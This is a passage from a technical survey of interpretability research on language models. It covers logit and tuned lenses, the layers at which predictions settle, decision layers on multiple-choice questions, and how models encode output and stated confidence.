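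Belrose and colleagues then checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions in the hidden state as the model does. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction. They removed each one from the model's hidden states by setting it to its average value and measured the change in the model's output. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Few probes have passed such a test, but passing it does not show that the model has reached the lens's prediction by that layer.

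A learned correction can introduce new errors. Training rewards the translator for matching the final output by any route, so the translator may do some of the work of later layers. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the hidden state at one layer might contain only "Texas". If "Texas" at that layer is usually followed by "Austin" in the output, the translator could learn to map one to the other. The answer would then seem to settle before the model had computed it. Barez and colleagues raise this concern and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more often than the logit lens does.

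Still, the tuned lens can give a different answer at an intermediate layer from the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples, which lead the models to answer wrongly. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the answers read with the lens were more accurate at an intermediate layer than at the last one.

The two lenses give very different results in the earliest layers. When Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers were outside the thousand most frequent. Training with KL divergence gives more weight to tokens that are often probable, so the tuned lens might simply have learned to favour them. To test this, they trained a new tuned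 lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers, so they attribute the pattern to the hidden states, which contain little information about the context at that depth.

It is hard to tell whether these guesses come from the model or the lens. When a translator can extract little from a hidden state, it keeps its loss low by producing something close to the model's average output, in which frequent tokens come first. If the model eventually outputs "the", a lens that shows "the" by default will make the model appear to have committed to it at layer 1.

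### How much the choice of lens matters

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst" in a completion. The logit lens showed the relevant activity only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens showed it six layers earlier and raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), by contrast, switching to the tuned lens made little difference to the results across layers. This exploratory check used 100 prompts and compared the scores of only two answer labels, one positive and one negative. The choice of lens may matter less when comparing two tokens than when finding the top-ranked token in a whole vocabulary.

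Both lenses can also miss information that could determine the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its hidden states. In a Llama model, the vector for naming a country's capital produced the right answer 88 per cent of the time, but each lens recovered the answer only 5.6 per cent of the time. The study found 14 such gaps with the logit lens, and 13 of them remained with a tuned lens. However, this tuned lens could only rescale and shift each number in the hidden state separately. The usual tuned lens uses a full matrix, which can also mix the numbers, so it might have closed more of the gaps.

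A commitment layer is the layer at which the output becomes readable through a particular lens, but the hidden states may contain what determines the output well before that. The measurement can also place commitment too early, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as Lincroft and colleagues point out.

The Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used to find "Texas", corrects for changes of form without any training to match the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how to compute it. For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in the hidden state would change the last hidden state at that position and at all later ones. Averaging this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix, J_l, which takes the place of the translator:

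`p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))`

Because the average includes later positions, this lens is better suited to finding concepts than to finding the layer at which the model settles on the next token. In an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts showed words related to the task until the last few layers, where they showed the predicted next token instead.

### Four rules for when an output has settled

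Suppose an 8-layer model reads "The capital of France is" and outputs "Paris". The table gives invented lens readouts for this example. Readout 0 comes from the embedding, and the others come from the hidden states after each layer.

| Readout | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
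| Top-ranked token | other | other | other | other | Paris | Lyon | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The first crossing is the earliest layer at which the eventual output ranks first, here layer 4. Gupta and colleagues use it to estimate the minimum computation a token needs. The measure doesn't reflect later reversals, such as the one at layer 5.

The saturation layer is the layer from which the top-ranked token no longer changes. In the example, it is layer 6, where "Paris" permanently regains the top rank it lost at layer 5. The saturation layer cannot come before the first crossing, and the two are the same if the token stays on top after first reaching it. Gupta and colleagues repeated two of their analyses with the last crossing instead of the first and found similar overall patterns, so the choice may matter less for averages over many words than for a single word.

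A probability threshold gives the first layer at which the output's probability reaches a chosen value. A threshold of 0.9 gives layer 8, and a threshold of 0.5 gives layer 7. Any token with a probability above 0.5 must rank first, so the output can't reach a threshold above 0.5 before the layer where it first becomes the top-ranked token. A high threshold also excludes many words. If the model's final probability for a word is only 0.6, the word never reaches 0.9, although its rank may have settled long before.

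The largest single-layer jump method finds the layer where the output's probability rises the most, which here is layer 7, with a rise of 0.35. Measured by surprisal, the largest change comes at layer 4, where the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.30 and surprisal falls by 3.4 nats, compared with 0.6 nats at layer 7. Probability gives more weight to the late steps that make a likely word nearly certain, and surprisal to the early steps that make an unlikely word plausible. Resolution depth, which Riccio and Maturo use, averages over all the changes in surprisal instead of using only the largest.

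Under the four rules, the same output settles at layer 4, 6, 7 or 8, which is between 50 and 100 per cent of the depth. The results differ because rank and probability depend on the competing tokens in different ways. "Paris" ranks first from layer 6 onwards, but its probability at that layer is only 0.40. The last two layers more than double it, so the probability of "Paris" settles later than its rank.

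The probability can also settle before the top-ranked token does. If "Lyon" stayed at 0.46 and "Paris" at 0.45 from layer 3 to layer 7, and the last layer raised "Paris" to 0.47, the saturation layer would be 8, even though the probability of "Paris" had been within 0.02 of its final value since layer 3. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny changes in probability can shift the saturation layer, so it helps to report the probabilities alongside it.

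The first crossing and the saturation layer also require the final output, which researchers know only after the model has run to the end. Methods that stop a model early to save computation need a rule that works without it, such as stopping once the top-ranked token has a large enough lead. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) tested such a rule on the 48-layer GPT2-XL. With this rule, the model predicted the next word correctly 35.9 per cent of the time at best. With a classifier trained to detect from the hidden state when the top token had saturated, it reached 40.0 per cent and skipped more layers. A large lead in an intermediate layer is thus an imperfect sign that the output has settled.

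Belrose and colleagues tested whether the saturation layer, which they call prediction depth, reflects how hard a question is. They compared it with the point in training at which Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing, reasoning that harder questions should take longer by both measures. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks with the tuned lens, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On one of those two, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. A researcher who used only the logit lens on this task would have concluded that answers learned late in training tend to settle in earlier layers.

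### How saturation spreads over the layers

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, described saturation in two models that are now mainly of historical interest. They projected the hidden states directly onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, for 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text. In a 24-layer version of GPT-2, 34 per cent of the outputs became the top-ranked token for good only in the last layer, 15 per cent in layer 23 and 9 per cent in layer 22. Only about 12 per cent settled in the first half of the network.

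In the other model, WikiLM, which has 16 layers, only 15 per cent of outputs settled in the last layer. About 35 per cent settled in the first half, including 14 per cent at layer 3 alone. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may settle later because it spreads its processing over more layers. But WikiLM was also trained on the same collection of Wikipedia articles that the test examples came from, and its vocabulary consists of whole words, whereas GPT-2's includes parts of words. The study can't show which of these differences explains the result.

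The large share in GPT-2's last layer could also have more than one cause. The layer may have changed the model's top token in some cases and, in others, only converted an existing prediction into the form that the unembedding uses. Repeating the count with a tuned lens would help distinguish these cases, although it might place some outputs at too early a layer.

Training can also change the saturation layer. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) first offer a reason why saturation happens. They argue that hidden states become steadily more similar to the last one, and that the final answer's probability rises with this similarity, so a token that takes the lead tends to keep it. The argument assumes that the hidden states follow an especially direct path through the layers. Real networks do this only approximately, so reversals like the one at layer 5 in the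 "Paris" example can still happen.

Jiang and colleagues then trained models with the output step applied at every layer, so that each layer had to produce a usable prediction. They applied this method to language models, including GPT-2, and to an image classifier, where many more outputs saturated early than after standard training. An output may therefore saturate late only because training never required the output step to work on earlier layers. Comparing saturation layers between words in one model partly avoids this problem, since the training is the same for every word.

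### Top tokens settle in rank order, even without training

After the top token has saturated, later layers still change the order of the tokens below it. Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the definition to these lower ranks, so the saturation layer for rank 2 is the layer from which the second-ranked token stays the same. In one of their examples from GPT2-XL, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

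They tested whether this order is typical on 60,000 tokens of news text. They used the logit lens because the tuned lens's correction may hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. On average, the first five ranks settled in order. To measure how consistently this happened, they took every pair of ranks that settled before the last layer and subtracted the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order, counting ties as wrong. The average score was 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that only about 59 per cent of pairs were in the right order. When they shuffled the saturation layers at random 1,000 times, the score was always lower, so the tendency is unlikely to be due to chance.

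The result also covers only positions where the top token settled within the first 85 per cent of the depth. Lioubashevski and colleagues excluded the rest so that enough layers remained to analyse. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, only about 37 per cent of outputs would have met this condition.

The same tendency appeared in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. Its score was 0.082, meaning that about 54 per cent of pairs were in the right order, which was again higher than chance. One likely reason is that every transformer keeps adding vectors to a running sum. Among tens of thousands of token scores, the gap between the highest and the second highest is usually wider than the gap between the second and the third, so a late addition is more likely to reorder the lower ranks than to displace the top-ranked token. The top-ranked token can also only move down, whereas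 the second-ranked token can move up or down.

Lioubashevski and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, in which the model works on one rank at a time and a signal in the hidden state switches it to the next rank once the current one is settled. A classifier predicted from a hidden state which of five ranks the trained model was supposedly working on with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But a similar classifier for three ranks reached 86 per cent in the untrained model, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Much of the information such a classifier uses must therefore come from the architecture.

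They also copied hidden states between positions with the same final prediction but very different saturation layers. In one pair, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settled at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they copied the layer 25 hidden state from "wanted" into the next layer's input at "the", the prediction at "the" settled immediately. Across 200 pairs, hidden states from the saturation layer or above often had this effect, while those from below it almost never did. This is consistent with a switch but could also happen without one, because the copied hidden state already ranks "artist" first if it comes from the saturation layer or above, but not if it comes from just below.

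Settling in rank order is weak evidence that a model has learned to choose its best word before evaluating alternatives, because some of that order also appears in the untrained network. The gap between 0.187 and 0.082 is a better guide to what training adds, but the comparison is rough because different numbers of positions and ranks may pass the selection in the trained and untrained networks.

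In the trained model, how early a token settles is related to whether it is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases where GPT2-XL's top-ranked token was wrong. If the second-ranked token had settled at least seven layers before the end, it was the correct word 32 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent if it settled only in the last layer. Easier contexts might account for part of this difference. The order of the lower-ranked tokens also affects what a model writes, because many systems choose at random among the most probable tokens. The layers above the saturation layer can therefore change the text even when they don't change the top-ranked token.

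## Where in the network outputs settle

How a model's output settles depends on the task. In running text, early layers seem to favour very common words, which later layers replace, at depths that vary by word, with words that fit the context. On multiple-choice questions, some models go from chance to nearly their final answer in a single layer. Part of this difference comes from the answer format, because a model that answers with a letter must find the right letter as well as the right answer.

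### Common words come first

Later layers mostly replace the very common tokens that the tuned lens shows after Pythia-6.9B's first layer. Gupta and colleagues tested the model on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They found that the ten most common tokens fell from more than 75 per cent of top-ranked tokens to about a third in the final output. Tokens outside the thousand most common rose from about 10 per cent in early layers to roughly 40 per cent at the end.

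Later layers replaced almost 80 per cent of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of those outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that a common token is the best guess without context, since the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

The lens may fall back on the model's average output when a hidden state contains little information. Retraining it with far less weight on "the" did not rule this out, and neither did the other checks. One check compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the final output. The averages matched, so the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall, but a lens that always returned the average output would also pass. The argument that a biased lens would favour common tokens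 at every layer, not just the early ones, is also inconclusive, because later hidden states contain more information and the lens would fall back on the average less.

### Options first, then a choice

Gupta and colleagues also tested prompts that allow only a few answers, including MMLU exam questions with options A to D and film reviews to classify as "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks together in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing after that. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter on MMLU switched repeatedly, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

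To test this without a lens, they copied the hidden state at the answer position of a film-review prompt into the same layer of an MMLU prompt. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but in later layers it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change happened near the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options in the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the change too late because near misses such as "neutral" held some of the top ranks.

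The patching result shows when the set of possible answers becomes fixed at the answer position. It doesn't show when the model picks one of them, because either sentiment word counted, regardless of the review's sentiment.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested where a model chooses its answer to a multiple-choice question. They reordered the options so that the correct letter changed, for example from A to B, and copied the last position's hidden state from one version into the other. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, copying below layer 24 rarely affected the answer, while copying at layer 24 or above switched it. They traced most of this effect to a single attention head in layer 24. With the logit lens, the largest rises in the letter's probability appeared only at layers 26 and 29, so relying on the lens alone would have placed the choice two to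 five layers too late.

### Testing the claim of a fixed decision layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) make the stronger claim that each model settles on an answer at one fixed layer. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets, with each question cut down to four options. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters, and averaged the rank of the model's final answer across questions. An average of 2.5 means the layer's ranking is no better than chance at predicting the final answer, and 1 means the final answer already ranks first on every question. The "hard decision layer" is the one where this average improves the most.

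| Model and dataset | Decision layer | Average rank of the final choice, one layer earlier → at that layer | Accuracy before → after → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.26 → 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.24 → 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 18 of 32 | 2.72 → 1.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 2.11 → 1.58 | 0.29 → 0.41 → 0.32 |
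| Granite-3.3-2B, SuperGPQA | 33 of 40 | 2.12 → 1.74 | 0.27 → 0.36 → 0.41 |

Qwen3-4B fits the claim very well. Between layers 24 and 25, the final choice on CommonsenseQA went from an almost random rank to first place on nearly every question. The decision layer was 25 on all four datasets, and accuracy at that layer was within 0.03 of the final accuracy.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the accuracy figures inconsistently, in one place as averages over all layers before and after the decision layer, and in another as values from the decision layer and the one before it. Averaging over many layers would make a gradual rise look like a jump. The rank figures come from neighbouring layers, so they are better evidence that the change is abrupt.

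Llama-3.1-8B's leading answer often changes after the decision layer. On MMLU-Pro, the final choice had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18. Since the lowest possible rank is 4, another letter must have ranked first on at least 33 of the 100 questions. After the decision layer, accuracy rose by a further 0.14 to 0.17 on three of the four datasets. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest removing the layers above the decision layer to save computation, but by their figures this would lower Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 0.80 to about 0.63.

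The definition would also produce a decision layer for a model that settled gradually. The final choice ranks first at the last layer by definition, so its average rank has to fall from around 2.5 to 1, and one step will always be the steepest. The share of the fall that happens in that step distinguishes sudden settling from gradual settling. The step covers 1.41 of the remaining 1.42 ranks for Qwen on CommonsenseQA, but only 0.38 of 1.12, or about a third, for Granite on SuperGPQA.

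The decision layer also varies between datasets in some models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's moves from 18 to 23 and Granite's from 32 to 33. Fine-tuning Llama on SuperGPQA moved its decision layer back to 18, although Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the layer as unaffected by fine-tuning. Noise may explain the move to 23. Llama's final accuracy on SuperGPQA was 0.32, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. When accuracy doesn't rise very steeply at any layer, 100 questions may be too few to identify the steepest rise reliably.

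The printed formula also contains a mistake. It subtracts the previous layer's average rank from the current layer's and takes the maximum, which would find the layer where the winning letter's average rank worsens the most. The reported results follow the verbal definition, so the mistake must be a reversed sign in the formula.

### How much depends on the letters

Changing the labels on the answer options changes how much the later layers contribute to accuracy. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested Qwen on the same questions with letters and with roman numerals, and the decision layer was layer 25 both times. Accuracy rose from 0.57 at that layer to 0.77 by the end with roman numerals, but only from 0.70 to 0.72 with letters.

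Wiegreffe and colleagues found a larger effect with unusual letters. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed Olmo first giving some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, then switching to the correct set at layer 29. In patching experiments, copying a hidden state from one of these prompts also reliably produced the new letter only from layer 29, compared with layer 24 for ordinary letters. Layer 29 was again the key layer when they kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, from letters to numbers. They suggest that layer 24 specifies a position in the list and layer 29 supplies the symbol at that position.

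Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, probed several token positions to separate the choice of an answer from the choice of its letter. They trained probes on school science questions to identify the correct option in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and tested the probes without retraining them. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the correct option's place in the list, mainly in the middle layers, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter but not the place, and the letter became readable only in late layers. The models therefore represent the correct option before the position where they have to answer, which a study of that position alone would miss.

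It is less clear how the models use this earlier information. Wong and colleagues took the part of the hidden state that the probe reads and copied only that part from one prompt into another. This had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the last token before the answer. They also changed a single direction at the line breaks after individual options, matching the options by letter, and in the Llama model this recovered 75 to 87 per cent of the difference in the answer's logit between the two prompts. The line breaks therefore contain something the model uses, even if it isn't what the first probe found.

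Wong and colleagues' results suggest that the hard decision layer may instead be where the letter becomes visible at the last position, after the model has already identified the correct option in earlier columns. Ranking the letters with a lens can't distinguish these two events.

### Sudden and gradual settling

Sudden changes also occur without letters. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) uses questions with 10 to 24 possible answers, so guessing would succeed 6 to 8 per cent of the time. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the answer was readable from the hidden state for 32 per cent of questions at layer 14 and 71 per cent at layer 15. Three other models showed similar one-layer jumps. Across the four models, the jump came at relative depths between 0.47 and 0.71.

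The same experiments also show that a model's confidence in an answer can keep building for several layers after that answer has won. A second measure, tightness, compares how closely the hidden states for one answer cluster together with how far apart the clusters for different answers are. Tightness rose at the jump and then more slowly for about ten layers. In Olmo, too, the letter's probability kept growing after layer 24 had determined which letter would win.

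An average changes abruptly only if most items change at the same layer. This is more likely in a multiple-choice test, where every prompt has the same layout and the model must always retrieve a label from a list. Running text is less uniform, and Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5, compared with around layer 20 for nouns and verbs. An average over a mix of such tokens would rise gradually even if each one settled in one step.

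The evidence for a decision layer in ordinary writing is thin. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tracked the ten most likely tokens while Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to maths problems. The top token tended to stabilise around layer 25, but less clearly than in the multiple-choice tests, and the other nine showed no consistent pattern.

### When the answer is a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with a single expected word, such as "The capital of France is ___", both with and without an instruction not to use that word. The word's probability, measured with the logit lens, stayed near zero through layer 21 and rose only in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers.

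Telling the model not to use a word often failed. When the model gave the word a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, 44 per cent of its sampled answers still contained the word with the instruction. In this group, the word's probability without the instruction looked almost the same for failures and successes, ending at 0.94 and 0.93. With the instruction, the probability kept rising in the failures and ended at 0.86, while in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22. Stopping the model at layer 25 would therefore make it more likely to output the forbidden word.

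A patching experiment on 250 prompts confirms that the last layers matter. Rana replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the one from the run without the instruction. When the instruction had worked, replacing the state after the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average. This is the instruction's full effect, since the output depends only on that final state. Replacing the state after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, so most of the suppression must happen in the last two layers, which can still read the instruction from earlier columns through attention.

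The patching doesn't rely on the logit lens, so the late drop in probability isn't an artefact of decoding. The near-zero probabilities before layer 22 are less certain. When the instruction had failed, replacing the hidden state at layer 20 already lowered the word's final probability by about 0.05 or more, so some information favouring the word was present before the lens could show it. Rana reran every experiment after correcting errors in an earlier version of the study, including normalising the last hidden state twice in the logit lens.

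The late rise may be partly a feature of this model family. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models from several families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts were brief stories about relatives that ended with a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word should be a relation like "daughter". In every model, words for relatives as a group became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the network. This happened latest in Qwen2.5, the family that includes Rana's model.

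### What the later layers still do

The answer is often readable by two-thirds of the depth, so the remaining layers may have little left to do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping one layer at a time, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten primary-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the vectors that later layers added to the residual stream, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less.

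They then skipped each layer only at positions up to a random point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect there, except for a few at the very top. But at the current position, skipping second-half layers changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping earlier layers did. This fits the logit lens results, in which predictions started to move towards the final ones around the middle of the network, measured by both KL divergence and overlap in the top five tokens.

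Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the prediction of the next token and does little to produce information that later positions can use. This refinement can determine the current output, because Rana's patching experiment shows that the last two layers can remove a word that would otherwise be the likely answer.

The division varies between models. Csordás and colleagues found similar results in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models and in two smaller Qwen 3 models. But in Qwen 3 32B, early layers seemed to work largely independently, and the model began combining information across positions only around layer 40 of 64.

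Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more depth for harder problems. With 20 examples tested at each level, their score for how much the later layers mattered stayed about the same as maths problems became harder and as questions required more steps of reasoning. Curth and colleagues found some evidence that larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, do use more depth for harder problems. In these models, the correct family relationship began to appear several layers earlier when a story required fewer steps to work it out. Smaller models mostly showed no such difference. Csordás and colleagues measured how each layer affected later positions, averaged over the answer, while Curth and colleagues measured when a one-word answer became readable at its own position. A harder question could delay the answer without changing which layers supply information to the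 rest of the text.

The final layers can also make a prediction less certain. In nearly all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the total probability of family words dipped near the end of the network. Entropy fell once these words became readable, then rose again in the last layers. In an extreme case, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct relation first on up to 50 per cent of the longest stories at intermediate layers, but on only 10 per cent at the last layer, where a blank to fill in often ranked first. The prompts weren't in the chat format that this model was trained to expect, which may explain part of the drop. Curth and colleagues suggest that the wider pattern may arise because the last layers correct overconfidence, but they did not test this.

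## Where the model encodes how sure it is

How sure a model is of its output can mean three things, and researchers look for each in a different place. Output confidence is the probability the model gives to the token it outputs, and it comes from the top of the column that predicts that token. Stated confidence is the rating the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right, so it comes from a later column. Hidden states can also contain a signal, read with a probe, that predicts whether the answer is right. The three can disagree. A model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and then write that it is 60 per cent sure, while a probe estimates a 0.3 chance that the answer is right.

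### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers with a confidence of 0.7, for example, are right 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

`ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence - accuracy|`

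Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 per cent of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 40 per cent of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.14.

Calibrated confidence may still be useless for picking out errors. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. This model would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

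*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining should produce calibrated answers to questions like those in the training data, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each possible answer. The argument doesn't cover models trained further with reinforcement learning. It also fails when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of each answer then depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet.

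### How the last layers adjust output confidence

Curth and colleagues suggested that the last layers correct overconfidence, and Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) found some support for this in *Calibration Across Layers*. They found that when several open models answered MMLU questions, the upper layers kept adjusting confidence after the decision had become certain. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which they could shift the hidden states to improve calibration without reducing accuracy.

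In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained one way a network can change its confidence with little effect on which token ranks first. A neuron is a number inside a feed-forward block that sets how much of a fixed vector the block adds to the residual stream. The paper studies "entropy neurons", which are in the last layer and add large vectors that hardly affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the unembedding maps about a dozen directions to almost nothing, and the vectors that entropy neurons add lie almost entirely in those directions.

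The added vector still affects the logits because it makes the hidden state larger. The final normalisation divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, so the parts that the unembedding uses become smaller, and all the logits shrink by the same factor. In the earlier example, "Paris", "Lyon" and "a" had logits of 5, 2 and 0. If an entropy neuron doubled the size of the hidden state, the logits would become 2.5, 1 and 0. The output confidence for "Paris" would drop from 0.947 to 0.77 and the entropy would rise from 0.23 to 0.68 nats, but the order of the tokens would stay the same.

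To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. They then repeated the test without letting the normalisation adjust to the new size. Preventing this adjustment made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

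One of these neurons seems to limit the model's confidence. When GPT-2 small reads the same 100 tokens twice, it becomes very confident the second time. Keeping the neuron from rising above its average value from the first reading reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron normally makes the model less confident. In ordinary web text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but reduced the penalty when the model was confidently wrong.

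Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in the training text. These neurons change each token's logit by a different amount, so they can change the ranking of tokens as well as the model's confidence.

Later work suggests that entropy neurons may also affect which token the model outputs. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) disabled them in models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested the models on prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training. This significantly shifted whether the models relied on the prompt or on their training. Rescaling all the logits can't reverse the order of two tokens, so if the top-ranked answers changed, the neurons must do more than rescale the logits.

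Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, barely changes these neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained models largely shared the same entropy neurons, with almost identical weights. So if post-training harms calibration, the cause is more likely to be a change in what activates these neurons or in other parts of the network.

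Reinforcement learning may change how sure a model is at layers well below the last one. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured entropy at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the base model, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, but after reinforcement learning it stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. Low entropy at a layer doesn't show that the output has settled, since the eventual output may not be among the likely tokens there.

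### Stated confidence comes from the columns after the answer

A model could work out its stated confidence only when asked for it, or it could compute the information it needs while processing the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on trivia questions in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating. Because the line break comes before the request, the model must compute any confidence information in the line break's column without having seen the request.

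Researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a different question. When the original question had a high confidence rating and the other a low one, the stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption caused by swapping itself. The effect of confidence was largest at layer 26, a relative depth of 0.42. Swaps at the next token had no such effect, even though a probe could also decode confidence there.

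To trace how information about confidence reaches the model's stated rating, the researchers blocked attention between positions in a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 per cent of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Preventing the position that produces the rating from attending to the line break changed about 21 per cent, mostly around layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from that position to the question and answer changed only about 10 per cent, no more than a control. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

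These layer ranges are approximate because each block covered 12 consecutive layers. Most ratings also stayed the same under every block, which suggests other routes exist. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the rating had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues think the information passed through some of the hundred or more tokens in between.

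The line break encodes more than the answer's probability. A probe at layer 40 explained 38 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10 per cent for six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token. None of these interventions affected the stated confidence.

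### Confidence before the answer

The position before the answer looks more important in a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They calibrated output confidence by dividing the logits by a constant chosen to minimise ECE on other questions, which has the same kind of effect on the probabilities as an entropy neuron. They obtained stated confidence separately, by showing the model its answer and asking for a rating.

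In Gemma 3 27B, a probe of the layer 37 hidden state at the last token before the answer explained 58 per cent of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39 per cent in stated confidence. Most of the information it gave about stated confidence wasn't available from calibrated confidence. But a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of calibrated confidence itself. The hidden state therefore contains much more information about how confident the model will be than about whether it will be right.

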